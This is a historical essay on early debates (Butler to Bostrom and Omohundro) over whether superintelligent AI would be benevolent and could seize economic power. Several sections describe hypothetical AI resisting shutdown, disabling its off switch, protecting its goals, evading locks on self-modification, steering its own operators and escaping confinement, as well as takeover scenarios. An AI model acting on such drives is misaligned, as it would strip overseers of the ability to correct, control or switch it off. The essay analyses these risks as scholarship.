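# Early arguments about whether superintelligent AI would be benevolent and could concentrate economic power

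## Who argued, where, and what the terms meant

A superintelligence is a mind much more capable than any human or human group at nearly all intellectual work. Between the early 1990s and about 2010, a small circle of philosophers, economists, programmers and amateurs argued about what such a mind would do, especially whether it would treat people well and whether it, or whoever owned it, could come to control the economy. They argued mostly on internet mailing lists, later on a blog and in a few papers, and often shortened "superintelligence" to "SI".

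Whether a superintelligent AI would be benevolent and whether it could concentrate economic power are separate questions. A machine that does whatever its owner asks and bears nobody ill will could still leave that owner holding most of the world's productive assets. A machine that cares about people might buy up half the world's industry to run it for their benefit. An uncaring machine with no money and no means of acting might harm nobody.

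Benevolence means acting for the good of humans because their good is one of the agent's own goals. Instrumental cooperation means treating humans well only because, and only while, it serves the agent's other goals. An indifferent agent has no goal that concerns humans, so it can harm them as a side effect of pursuing its goals. Benevolence and instrumental cooperation look the same from outside as long as the machine needs people, so good behaviour by a weak machine is poor evidence of how a strong one would behave.

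Economic takeover means gaining control of most productive assets without a war, through purchase, competition, fraud or coercion. Power concentration is a broader term for a situation in which one person, group, firm, government or machine can override everyone else.

### From Butler to Vinge

The English writer Samuel Butler separated the two questions in June 1863, probably without meaning to. In *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to the Press of Christchurch, New Zealand, he predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world and its inhabitants". He also expected them to treat people kindly, as people mostly treat their horses and dogs, because they would depend on people to build, feed and repair them. This is instrumental cooperation, and Butler saw that the dependence behind it would end once machines could reproduce without help. He called for "war to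 the death" against every machine. It is hard to tell how seriously he meant this, since he signed himself Cellarius and joked about a fertile union between two steam engines. Still, he wanted to stop the machines even though he thought people would probably be better off under them, which makes the loss of control an objection in its own right.

The mathematician Alan Turing made the same forecast about power in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected thinking machines to outstrip "our feeble powers" before long and to take control at some stage.

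I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, argued in *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959) that a good enough machine could design a better one, and that an "explosion" would then occur. He wrote that the result might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

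Six years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good turned this into an argument from a definition. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, its successors could do better still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term still used for any feedback process in which a machine improves its own design and so becomes better at improving it.

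The argument implies that machines would become more intelligent, but not how quickly. If the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and each later machine needs half as long as the one before, the whole infinite series takes two years, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2. If the easy improvements come first and each step instead takes twice as long as the last, ten steps take 1,023 years. Good's definition is compatible with both. The mathematician John von Neumann had come close to the idea in 1948 and 1949, as shown by quotations in *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012), a timeline on the forum Less Wrong. He held that automata below a critical level of complexity can only build simpler automata, while those above it can build more complex ones and the process "can become explosive". This threshold is where an explosion could start, but it doesn't determine how fast the explosion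 would be.

Later writers called the passage from roughly human to far superhuman ability "takeoff" and argued about how fast it would be. A hard takeoff lasts days to months, and a soft one lasts years to decades. In a local takeoff, one project pulls far ahead of the rest of the world. *A History of Transhumanist Thought*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, put the doubling time of the modern world economy at about fifteen years. At that rate, ordinary economic growth would add less than three per cent during a six-month takeoff.

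An article in Gizmodo drew attention to two parts of Good's paper that people tend to leave out when they quote it. One is the opening sentence, where Good wrote that the survival of man depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. The other is a condition on his best-known line, that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. Good added that this holds only if the machine is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". So he wanted the machine built soon but was unsure that anyone could control it.

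By the end of the decade he had thought harder about control. Good (1970), in *Some future social repercussions of computers*, repeated his view that the machine would arrive within a few decades and proposed an association to deal with the dangers. He also took up the suggestion that people could simply switch off the power, in a passage that lukeprog reproduces. The machine could recommend its own operators, Good replied, and recommend that they be paid well. It could pick older men with no fear of losing their jobs, and afterwards replace them with robots. He concluded that one has to watch the machine's "motivation", much as one does with politicians. Here the two questions meet: the machine gains its hold through hiring and pay, with no violence until late in the story, and what it does with that hold depends on what it wants. (In 1966 a writer named Cade had already warned that states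 would feel forced to hand their decisions to such machines.)

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and a science-fiction novelist, gave the idea its popular name, the "singularity", meaning the point beyond which, on this view, nobody can foresee events. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge (1993) forecast that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end soon after. He thought human competitiveness made the singularity inevitable, though people could still choose the starting conditions. He did not believe that confining the machine would work, arguing that a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers will sooner or later come up with "helpful advice" that sets him free.

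### The lists, the institute and the blog

In 1988 Max More, a British philosopher then called Max O'Connor, and Tom W. Bell, a fellow student at the University of Southern California, started a magazine called *Extropy*, a word they coined for the opposite of entropy. The Extropians mailing list began in 1991 and grew around the magazine and the Extropy Institute, which followed in 1992. The list's subscribers were transhumanists, people who want to use technology to exceed human limits. Nick Bostrom recalled that many people in the mid-1990s first encountered transhumanist ideas there.

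The list had a political creed. In *The Extropian Principles*, More (1996) posted five principles, the fifth of which, "spontaneous order", held that free markets coordinate people better than any central authority and decentralise power. More described history as moving away from "tribalism, feudalism, authoritarianism, and democracy" towards a system of autonomous agents linked by trade. In *Cosmos-Politanism*, the historians Duncan Bell and Apolline Taillandier (2024), who worked partly from the list's archives, report that some extropians would have kept a minimal state, while most wanted private police, defence and money. They write that More thought economic success reflected moral superiority and that concern for equality did not justify interfering with individual rights.

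Someone who believes that free exchange disperses power will be slow to accept that a machine could buy the economy through free exchange, and may see nothing wrong with it if every sale was voluntary. More's principles also included "dynamic optimism" and a dislike of doomsday predictions, by which he meant those of environmentalists, so anyone who predicted ruin from AI was arguing against the outlook he promoted. But More claimed only that extropians shared these attitudes "to various degrees", and the list also attracted people who were interested in the futurism and never adopted the politics.

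Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher, was the most important dissenter. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, while at the London School of Economics, partly to make room for other political views, and directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford from 2005. He doubted that the invisible hand would preserve unprofitable things that people value, such as leisure and play. Bell and Taillandier contrast his calls for coordination between states with More's rejection of the state. Bostrom coined the word "singleton" for a world with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This was almost exactly what extropians wanted to avoid, but Bostrom thought it could be a danger or a remedy, depending on who built it and how. More later softened his position as well, replacing "spontaneous order" with "open society".

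Taillandier (2021), in *"Staring into the Singularity" and Other Posthuman Tales*, reads this as a quarrel within liberalism. She finds several partly conflicting ideas in the movement about what drives history: individuals' freedom to remake themselves, the market's ability to organize knowledge, and the aggregation of everyone's interests over the long term. Her reading fits the list well, since two members could both want a free and prosperous future but disagree about whether a market would deliver it once one trader was vastly cleverer than the rest.

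Several other regulars took part in the argument. Robin Hanson, an economist later at George Mason University, pressed people to say which economic mechanism they had in mind. Anders Sandberg, whom Bostrom called a "walking encyclopedia", was a neuroscience student in Sweden. Eric Watt Forste contributed to the 1996 exchange about trade, law and superintelligence. Dan Clemmensen, who described himself as an outsider to AI research, wrote one of the first takeover scenarios. In *Paths to the Singularity* (Clemmensen, 1996), he explained in detail how he expected a self-improving program on the internet to acquire a controlling interest in the companies it needed, but he declined on principle to guess the program's motives.

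Hanson thought the singularity talk wandered too much for anyone to examine it properly, so for *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Hanson 1998) he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge. He also invited people well outside the Extropians mailing list, including I. J. Good, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, the physicist Freeman Dyson and the economists Hal Varian and Brad De Long. Thirteen people replied, Vinge answered them, and the Extropians list held an open discussion for two weeks in September.

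Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI who was still a teenager in 1996, was also on Hanson's list of invitees. In 2000 he started a second mailing list, SL4, for people who were no longer startled by radical ideas about the future. The name stands for "shock level four", the top of his scale of how startling such ideas are. That year he also helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small non-profit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Its aim was what Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, a self-improving machine designed to be benevolent and stay that way. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, also wanted a benevolent machine but disagreed with Yudkowsky about how to get one. From late 2006 Hanson and Yudkowsky both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias, where the argument reached more readers and the posts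 grew longer and more careful.

### Uploads and nanotechnology

Hardly anyone in these debates discussed AI by itself. Two other imagined technologies kept coming in, and each changes the argument.

An upload, or emulation, is a software copy of a particular human brain that thinks and works as the person would. Bostrom described three steps for making one: scan the brain in enough detail, perhaps in thin slices under powerful microscopes; use the scan to reconstruct the network of neurons and combine it with models of how each type of neuron behaves; then run the result on a powerful computer. An upload would start with human motives, good or bad, so the question of whether it would be benevolent looks more familiar. The question of economic power becomes stranger, because an owner can copy software, and labour markets have never had a worker who exists in a million copies.

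Nanotechnology in these debates means hypothetical machines that build products atom by atom and can copy themselves. The engineer Eric Drexler set out the idea in *Engines of Creation* (1986). His central device, the assembler, could build nearly anything, including another assembler, so the number of assemblers could keep doubling and productive capacity could grow very large in a short time. An AI with assemblers would no longer need to buy factories or stay on good terms with the people who work in them, so Butler's reason for expecting kindness would no longer apply.

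The Nobel laureate chemist Richard Smalley held that non-biological assemblers are impossible. Bostrom replied in his history that no published critique had found a significant flaw in Drexler's reasoning, but he conceded that little of the well-funded work called nanotechnology had anything to do with assemblers. A takeover scenario that requires assemblers therefore depends on this disputed question as well as on its other assumptions.

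### What could count as evidence

Nobody in 1996 could test a superintelligence, so people argued from concepts (does a more intelligent being have to be kinder?), economics (why do strong parties trade with weak ones instead of robbing them?), history, mathematical models and invented scenarios.

These don't all carry the same weight. One good counterexample can refute the claim that intelligence always brings kindness, but it doesn't show how a particular machine will turn out. A model shows what follows from its assumptions, so people then argue about the assumptions. Historical precedents are real events, but none of them involves a mind above the human level. A scenario like Clemmensen's shows at most that something could happen. Its detail makes it seem likely, even though each extra step it depends on makes it less likely. The few experiments and surveys could not test a superintelligent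 machine directly, so they studied people playing the machine's part, much weaker programs, or the opinions of experts.

Dated forecasts are the exception, since they can be checked once the date passes. Vinge's thirty years ended in 2023 and Good's few decades well before that, and no machine meeting Good's definition had appeared. This counts against their timing but has little bearing on their claims about what such a machine would do.

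Early posts to the Extropians list were private by agreement among the subscribers. lukeprog dated the end of that period to 1998, but conceded that he was probably wrong after the programmer Wei Dai, who made a public copy of the archive, found messages in it from 1996 and 1997. More's message of 25 July 1996 fits the earlier date. He reposted his principles because the list had just moved to a new server and its messages were now appearing in an archive. About five years of posts are therefore not public, so nobody can safely say who first made an argument that appears in the autumn of 1996.

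Some of the surviving texts are incomplete. In the archived copy of More's principles, several sentences break off in the middle. Clemmensen believed his paper was lost until Damien Broderick, an Australian writer, reposted it to SL4 from his own copy in January 2002. The posts were also informal and often first thoughts. Clemmensen said in 2002 that he had changed his mind about the need for new computer peripherals shortly after writing his paper. Bostrom said the quality of the postings varied, "putting it mildly", but he thought the best were well ahead of the printed literature. He was a participant, which is a reason to discount his praise slightly.

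The public archive holds roughly 130,000 messages from about 2,000 authors, but far fewer people argued at length about superintelligence, and they had read the same books. More's recommended reading included Drexler's *Engines of Creation* and Hans Moravec's *Mind Children*, on the future of robots, alongside Ayn Rand's *Atlas Shrugged* and David Friedman's case for a society without government. When several extropians agreed that a market would restrain a superintelligence, or that nanotechnology was coming, their opinions were therefore not fully independent.

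## Philosophical arguments on whether intelligence brings good will

People who expected a superintelligence to be kind usually argued either that it would discover what is right and therefore do it, or that it would have so many interests that hurting people would interfere with most of them. Critics answered that intelligence can serve any goal, and that more computing power, money and raw material would help achieve nearly all goals. A few people thought the argument about goals was irrelevant because competition among machines would decide which motives survived.

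### Moral truth as a guarantee

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who became one of the best-known pessimists about AI, started out on the other side. In the late 1990s he believed that a superintelligence would do the right thing simply because it was superintelligent. In September 2008 he took this belief apart on Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky, in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, calls his younger self "Eliezer1997" and restates the old case, which comes to this:

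1. Either some things are truly right, or nothing matters at all. If nothing matters, no choice is worse than any other, so people can ignore that possibility.
2. People have failed to find out what is right in 2,500 years of philosophy, but a superintelligence could find out.
3. Any mind that works out what it should do will do it.
4. So a superintelligence would do what is right, and people should build one as soon as they can.

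The first step uses expected value. Let p be the probability that life has meaning, and give every outcome a value of zero if it has none. The expected advantage of building the machine is then p times its advantage in a meaningful world. Lowering p shrinks the advantage but never turns it into a disadvantage, so it is correct to leave the meaningless world out of the decision. Eliezer1997 then used this result against his critics. He argued that anyone who warned that a superintelligence would wipe out humanity was claiming either that doing so is right, which they had no reason to think, or that nothing is right, in which case they had no grounds for complaint.

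This leaves out a third possibility, that killing everyone is wrong and the machine knows it but does it anyway. Suppose building the machine is worth +100 if it acts on the moral truth it finds, which has probability q, and −100 if it doesn't. The expected advantage of building it is now p × (200q − 100). The decision still doesn't depend on p, but it does depend on q, and building the machine is a mistake if q is below one half. The argument about meaning gives no information about q.

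The older Yudkowsky located the error in the same place. His younger self had thought of "should" as a kind of pure compulsion that any mind deriving it would have to obey. *That Tiny Note of Discord*, the next post in the series, describes the flaw as equating "universally compelling argument" with "right" without justification. There may be no argument that compels every possible mind, and if there is one, it needn't recommend anything people would call right.

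Eliezer1997 had also encountered the standard objection that nobody can derive an "ought" from pure logic, because an "ought" only follows from other "oughts". He replied that the same reasoning would show that nothing exists, since things only come from other things. He then grouped morality with consciousness and existence as three "hard problems". He guessed that they were linked and involved physics that people could not grasp, and concluded that this was another reason to build a superintelligence. Looking back, Yudkowsky thought he had been trying to plan around his own confusion instead of clearing it up. He also noticed that he had been good at refuting other people but had never tried as hard to refute himself.

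Yudkowsky warned that he was reconstructing his earlier argument from memory and refused to reread his old writings, so the 2008 version could be tidier or sillier than the original. An exchange archived under December 1998 suggests that he didn't exaggerate. Another subscriber to the list said that, moral or not, people would want to make sure the machines were kind to humans and let them upload. Yudkowsky answered that making sure of this would be immoral, "Every bit as immoral as torturing little children to death". His answer follows from his premises, because if pure reasoning leads a machine to the truth, a programmer who builds in a fondness for humans is corrupting that reasoning.

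He abandoned this view around 2001, and later told readers to treat anything he had written up to that year as the work of a different person with the same name. By then he was working on Friendly AI, an approach based on the opposite view of what programmers should build in.

Philosophers call the disputed premise moral internalism, the view that sincerely judging an act to be right gives a person some motive to do it. The premise came up again when Yudkowsky asked the economist Bryan Caplan which part of the modern case for worrying about AI he denied. Caplan (2016) agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and said he assumed that the other statements in that part of the case, including the falsity of moral internalism, meant roughly the same thing. The statements are not quite equivalent. Someone could accept internalism and still expect AIs to behave badly, on the ground that there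 are no moral truths for them to find. It is also possible to believe in moral truths but think that a mind can know them without being motivated to act on them.

Some people seem to know perfectly well what is wrong without being bothered by it. Internalists reply that such people don't really make moral judgments and only know what others call wrong. But that reply doesn't help anyone who has to live with a superintelligence, because a machine could predict every moral verdict humans would ever reach without making a moral judgment in the internalist's strict sense.

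A better defence of the moral-truth view is that the machines people worry about are general reasoners, good at physics, law and everything else, so it would be odd if they couldn't reason about ethics too. Evolution shaped people to breed, yet they reasoned their way to moral conclusions that have nothing to do with breeding. A machine capable of physics could probably learn ethics, but it could also conclude that suffering is bad without caring about it. Evolution also gave people sympathy and shame, and moral reasoning may work partly by extending those feelings to strangers. If so, a machine without the feelings would have nothing to extend. Nobody knows how much of human morality reason could have produced without them, so this defence leaves the moral-truth view possible but doesn't prove it.

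In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom accepted that a superintelligence could do ethics better than people, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning and weighing evidence. He proposed asking the machine how people would judge an outcome if they had more time, memory and intelligence to think about it. But he insisted that the machine's original motives are up to its designers. The computer scientist J. Storrs Hall argued that machines could be more moral than people. As a claim about what is possible, this is compatible with Bostrom's position, because a machine that starts with good aims might stick to them better than people do. The stronger claim that machines would be more moral requires the premise that Yudkowsky abandoned, that intelligence brings good will.

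### Many projects in one mind

A machine might also leave people alone because it has better things to do. Eric Watt Forste argued this on the Extropians list on 3 September 1996. Another subscriber had imagined a machine a million times faster than a human brain that steers society through subtle suggestions while looking perfectly decent, and had put the odds on such a machine, if it were malicious and the only one of its kind, to annihilate humanity within decades. Forste (1996), in *Thinking about the future*, had no quarrel with the power. Mere books by mere humans had caused turmoil enough, he noted. He doubted the motive:

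1. A superintelligence would value many things and run many projects at once.
2. Most of those projects would go better with the cooperation of human civilization.
3. Destroying civilization would therefore get in the way of most of what the machine wanted.
4. A mind weighs its projects against one another, so the others would damp down a destructive one, and greater intelligence would make the damping stronger.

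Forste compared this with human bloodlust, which is usually overridden by the desire for sex, money and what he called "power-by-consent", because a taste for violence does little to help people get any of them in modern civilization. He conceded that this restraint is weaker where violence is routine. He also wondered whether he was refusing to face the problem and asked for solid counterarguments.

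In Forste's own comparison, violence is a poor way to get money in a modern city. This is because the victims can refuse to trade, call the police or hit back. If they could do none of these things, the desire for money would no longer restrain anybody. Forste described instrumental cooperation, which lasts only as long as people have something the machine needs and can withhold it. His economic argument from markets has the same limit.

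Dan Clemmensen had disputed the need a few days earlier. Forste had told him that humans collectively hold a good deal of computational power, and that a sensible mind asks existing researchers before working everything out for itself, as people look things up on the Web. Clemmensen (1996), in a reply of 31 August headed "The SI That Ate Chicago", agreed that this would hold in the early stages. But he expected the machine would soon be able to work out a piece of knowledge from scratch faster than it could get it from a human. It could also offer to host an upload of anyone who wished, and once enough people had accepted, the knowledge that only flesh-and-blood humans possessed would no longer be worth much. On this account, Forste's argument holds at first but stops protecting people at about the time they would need it most.

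Clemmensen had also said that the machine might destroy humanity as a trivial side effect of doing something else. Forste's damping mechanism doesn't cover that case, because it relies on other wishes to counter a wish to destroy, and an indifferent machine has no wish to destroy. If anything, a machine with a thousand projects needs more land, metal and energy than a machine with one.

Pluralism is more promising if human welfare is one of the many things the machine values. People's share of resources then depends on how the machine trades off its values. Suppose it gives human welfare one per cent of the total weight. If every extra unit of resources is worth as much to a project as the last, the machine does best by putting everything into the project with the highest weight, and people get nothing. If returns diminish, so that each doubling of a project's resources adds the same amount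 of value, the best division matches the weights and people get one per cent. One per cent might be plenty. Bostrom remarked in his 2003 paper that if the benefits of superintelligence are vast, even a tiny share could guarantee a person a very long and very good life.

The hopeful version therefore needs a machine that cares a little about people and has diminishing returns on everything else. Forste's evidence for rich, many-sided minds was the behaviour of the brightest humans, but nearly all of them have some built-in concern for other people, and a machine might not.

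### Ends that intelligence does not choose

Nick Bostrom warned in January 1997 against assuming that human psychology carries over to machines. In *Superintelligences' motivation*, Bostrom (1997) imagined a superintelligence that thoroughly understands and fully controls its own workings, perhaps using a robot arm to rewire itself. He called such a system "autopotent" and thought that superintelligences would tend to become autopotent, either because people let them or through their own cunning.

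Suppose the builders of this machine motivate it with pleasure and pain, and reward it for solving a difficult physics problem. The machine would care about the physics only as a way to get the reward. But it could get the reward much faster by switching the pleasure on directly, at maximum intensity and for as long as it likes. It could even put itself into exactly the state that solving the problem would have produced. It would then have no interest in the physics or any other task. Bostrom concluded that "no stable autopotent agent could be an egoistic hedonist".

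His remedy was to give the machine an ultimate goal outside itself. If the goal is for the problem to be solved, neither feeling pleased nor falsely believing it is solved achieves that goal. The machine can predict this, so it has no reason to tamper with itself. Pleasure and pain might still play a part if the machine's external values included one against tampering with its own motivation.

Bostrom used the argument against the hope, which he considered popular and suspicious, that superintelligences would be spiritual or intellectual beings with little interest in safety, influence or computing power. He argued that people pursue music and pure mathematics partly because they enjoy them, but a machine that can attach pleasure to any activity may as well attach it to something useful. There is no reason to expect such a machine to cherish spiritual things unless somebody built it specifically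 to do so.

A self-pleasing machine could still be dangerous. To keep its pleasure going indefinitely, it would need a power supply and would need to keep people from switching it off, so it might have reasons to control part of the world even if it had otherwise lost interest in it. The argument also applies only to machines that work for reward. It doesn't establish what external goal a machine would have instead, or whether that goal would be any better for people.

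Bostrom ended by forecasting that once technology lets agents choose their own desires, the long-run future will depend on physical limits and on the higher-order desires (desires about what to desire) of whoever has the most power at the time. Rasmussen (1997) replied the same day that ordinary human motives were the greater danger. He wrote that one madman with a recipe for "Gray Goo", self-copying nanotechnology that devours everything, could destroy the world, and that if a technological elite held the power, there would be masses of people with nothing to lose. Rasmussen offered no theory of motivation, but he noticed that the goals of the people around the machine matter too, and more intelligence doesn't automatically improve those either.

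In his comment for Robin Hanson's 1998 discussion of Vinge, Bostrom wrote that he saw nothing implausible about a superintelligence whose sole purpose is to turn the matter of the universe into as many park benches as possible, though he found it hard to see why anybody would build one. He thought the idea that a sufficiently intelligent being will revolt and take up some worthy goal was at most a law of human psychology.

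By 2003 the benches had become paperclips and Bostrom had an explanation of how such a machine might come about. A well-meaning team could make a big mistake in designing its goals, and the machine would then convert the Earth, and afterwards growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. He also described a failure that doesn't require a mistake: the creators could build the machine to serve only themselves. Greater intelligence would not correct that goal any more than it would correct the paperclips. The general position runs as follows:

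1. Intelligence, in the sense that makes a machine powerful, is skill at predicting what will happen and finding means to an end.
2. That skill works equally well for any end, so having more of it doesn't favour one end over another.
3. A mind judges a proposed change in its ends by the ends it has now, and by that standard it will nearly always reject the change.
4. So a mind can become far more intelligent without becoming any kinder.

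The third premise addresses the possibility that a machine might start with a silly goal and later reconsider it. Bostrom argued that a rational machine whose top goal is X has no reason to become one that wants Y if the change would make X less likely. By the same reasoning, a good machine would stay good. He wrote that a friend who tries to turn himself into someone who wants to hurt you was never your friend. He made an exception for people, who have competing drives and often no identifiable top goal, and recommended building superintelligence with an explicit top goal so that the argument would apply to it. The argument doesn't rule out that a machine with goals as muddled as a person's might drift, for better or worse.

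Bostrom (2012) later gave this position its usual name, the orthogonality thesis, in *The Superintelligent Will*. The thesis is that, with some caveats, more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal. Much of the remaining disagreement is about the word "intelligence". A philosopher may say that a being that devotes the universe to paperclips isn't intelligent, because real intelligence includes good judgment about ends. The word can be used that way, but then a machine could out-plan every government and company on Earth without counting as intelligent, and people would still have to worry about it.

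The thesis is also easy to overuse. It refutes the claim that superintelligence guarantees kindness by showing that other kinds of mind are possible, but it can't show which kinds are likely. Because programmers try to build things that people want, the odds of a benevolent machine depend on how often and how badly they fail, not on how rare benevolent goals are among all possible goals. Bostrom reasonably wondered in 1998 who would build a park-bench machine, a question the thesis can't settle.

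### Means that serve almost any end

Indifference would matter less if most indifferent machines kept to themselves. A machine that only wants to prove theorems doesn't sound like a threat. Clemmensen gave the reason for doubting this in his message of 31 August 1996. He had already argued that the superintelligence to worry about was one whose primary goal was to become more intelligent still, a point that Forste liked. Now he added that the primary goal hardly mattered, because a more intelligent machine would reach most other goals more readily too. More intelligence was therefore likely to be an intermediate goal on the way to any of them. He applied the rule to people as well: the quickest way for humanity to get nanotechnology and uploading was probably to build the superintelligence first. (He expected the singularity within ten years, so by 2006.)

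Three weeks later Clemmensen extended the idea. He thought the machine would compress its own mass into something like a neutron star to speed up its thinking. It would not send probes to other stars, because it would think so fast that any return from outside the solar system would lie too far in its future to be worth the mass of a probe. Hanson (1996) asked what process would make such machines converge on a preference that gave almost no weight to long-term returns, and saw no reason why hardware should determine how much a mind discounts the future.

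Hanson was right about this. Clemmensen began with a claim about means that suit nearly every goal, but then assumed a particular goal, impatience. A round trip to the nearest star, about four light years away, takes at least eight years, which would feel like eight million years to a mind running a million times faster than a human one. Whether such a mind would object to the wait depends on what it wants. Hanson also doubted the means, asking why a machine would understand itself better than people understand themselves, and why such understanding would lead to much improvement.

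Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, turned Clemmensen's remark into a systematic argument. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper that appeared in the proceedings of the First AGI Conference in February 2008, takes aim at the belief that AI systems with harmless goals will be harmless. He presented it in a ten-minute talk in Memphis that March, and the transcript, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, uses a robot that only wants to play chess. The core of the argument is short:

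1. An intelligent system takes the actions in the world that are most likely to achieve its goal, whatever the goal and whatever the method of building it.
2. For almost any goal, improving itself, keeping the goal unchanged, staying switched on and acquiring resources all make success more likely.
3. A sufficiently powerful system can work this out.
4. So, unless its designers take great care, it will do these things, and it won't care whom it hurts on the way.

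Omohundro first argues that an AI system would try to improve itself, because a better algorithm would benefit it for the rest of its future. If designers locked the system out of its own code, it would look for a way around the lock. If they gave it a revulsion against changing itself, it could build other agents to do the work, or add a new layer on top of its code and improve that layer. He considers it hopeless to try to close every loophole and thinks it better to make sure that self-improving systems have good aims.

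A system that expects to rewrite itself has to be clear about its goals, or a later version may pursue different ones. Omohundro applies the expected utility theorem from economics to this problem. A utility function gives each outcome a number for how desirable it is. According to the theorem, an agent must act as if it maximizes the average of those numbers, weighted by probability, or be open to exploitation. His example is a traveller who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis. If she will pay a dollar for each move to a city she prefers, a full circuit costs her three dollars and returns her to where she began. Markets and natural selection act only against weaknesses that a rival is currently exploiting. A system that inspects its own design can look for every weakness, including those nobody has found yet.

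Omohundro next argues that an agent will usually protect its goal from change. In his example, a malicious arsonist persuades a book-loving agent to burn books, which is a disaster by the agent's original standard. He allows three exceptions. An agent might change its goal if that goal refers to the stored goal itself, such as wanting the stored value to be zero. It might delete parts of a bulky utility function that it expects never to use. The third exception comes from game theory, and Omohundro credits it to Carl Shulman. An agent may benefit from giving itself a real desire for revenge and showing it to others, because a threat it truly wants to carry out deters them.

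A chess robot will protect itself because it can't play chess once it is switched off, and it will try to get more space, time, matter and energy because they help with almost any goal. Left to itself, Omohundro said, it would behave like a human sociopath obsessed with chess. He also addressed Bostrom's worry about self-administered pleasure, by then called "wireheading" after experiments in which rats with wires in their brains pressed a lever for pleasure and ignored food. A robot whose goal is to maximize its internal count of wins can simply raise the count, but doing so gains it nothing if its goal is to win games in the world. Bostrom had proposed the same remedy eleven years earlier. Its drawback is that it gives the machine a reason to act on the world.

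*The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Responsible Intelligent Systems research group at Utrecht University, objects that a program's goals have meaning only within its search space, the set of possibilities it examines. An ordinary chess program examines only moves on a board, and none of them involves someone unplugging it. This is a good objection to the claim that existing chess programs want to survive. It works less well against Omohundro's first premise, which concerns systems that choose among actions in the world. In practice, the objection's strength depends on the range of actions a given machine considers, and a machine able to run a company or take over an economy would have to consider a very wide range.

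Another weak point is the word "almost". An article in Scientific American restates the argument with a robot whose only purpose is to fetch coffee. It can't fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has an incentive to disable its off switch. But that incentive depends on the robot expecting less coffee to arrive if it is off. If an identical robot is ready to take over, it has little reason to resist. A reason to gather resources may also be too weak to act on. If the robot already succeeds 999 times in 1,000, taking over the power company could add at most one success in 1,000, and trying would carry its own risks. The argument is strongest for goals that can never be completed, such as more chess, more paperclips or more profit.

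The expected utility theorem requires only that an agent be consistent, and an agent can consistently want very little, or want above all to let people switch it off. To conclude that an agent will seek resources, one must also assume that it cares about how large parts of the world turn out over a long time. Omohundro's conclusion allows for this, since he claimed only that harm would follow without careful design. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2018), Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology, examined from four angles the joint theory that goals are independent of intelligence and that most goals call for the same means. He found both parts open to criticism but none of the criticisms conclusive. That seems a fair verdict on the argument about means, which shows that most ambitious goals would create pressure to pursue those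 means, though the strength of the pressure depends on the details.

### Competition instead of design

Unlike the writers discussed so far, Eugene Leitl, at the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich, expected that neither a machine's builders nor the machine itself would settle its motives. In early September 1996 he told the Extropians list that he suspected a "Darwinian" future, and his motto was "Darwin days, even in the digital Eden." In that future, superhuman minds would rapidly use up the easiest resources to reach, starting with the asteroids, the comets and the airless moons, and people might have no choice about whether such minds left them anything.

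Robbins (1996), in *Darwinian Extropy*, disagreed. Tim Robbins, who described himself as an economist, assumed that people would design the first such minds to be benign. He also thought that Leitl misunderstood evolution. If natural selection simply rewarded efficiency, nature would never have got past the bacterium, which is still winning. Selection within a species often comes down to what is "sexy", and that is arbitrary and different for a peacock and a person. Masai tribesmen don't try to become New York stockbrokers, although a stockbroker has more resources and a longer life. A superhuman mind would be more complex than a human one, so Robbins expected its motives to be even harder to reduce to efficiency. And if such minds really were insatiable, he asked, why hadn't somebody else's already consumed the stars? (He allowed that humanity might be the first to get this far.)

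Robbins had mistakenly directed these remarks at Max More. The next day, Robbins (1996) corrected the name and added that a drive to consume and reproduce usually belongs to the lower mind, or to no mind at all, and that higher minds can control it.

Bostrom wrote the fullest version of the Darwinian argument. He had begun it by 2001, to judge by a message that Wilson (2004) quoted on SL4, and in Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, he set out to undermine the comfortable belief that evolution can be trusted to lead somewhere good. His argument has these parts:

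1. Future minds, whether uploads or AIs, will differ in what they want, and they can copy themselves.
2. Copies keep the motives of the original.
3. Minds that spend everything on growth will grow faster than minds that spend some of it on love, play, art or friendship.
4. Nobody restrains the competition.
5. So the minds that care only about growth will end up with nearly everything, whatever the original designers intended.

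A group whose wealth grows slightly faster than everyone else's can eventually own most of the world's wealth if the advantage lasts. Suppose one per cent of the world's wealth belongs to owners who reinvest everything and grow by 5 per cent a year, while the rest grows by 4 per cent. These owners will hold half of all wealth in about 480 years. If their wealth instead doubles relative to everyone else's each month, they will hold half in less than seven months. Bostrom thought that a population of uploads might double in days, since software can be copied quickly and the copies don't need to grow up.

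He described two ways this could end badly without an evil machine or even a mistake. In one, uploads outsource more and more of their thinking to specialized modules, first arithmetic, then language, then decisions about their own lives, until the economy is richer and more intelligent than ever but no one in it is conscious. In the other, the workers remain conscious but do nothing but drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

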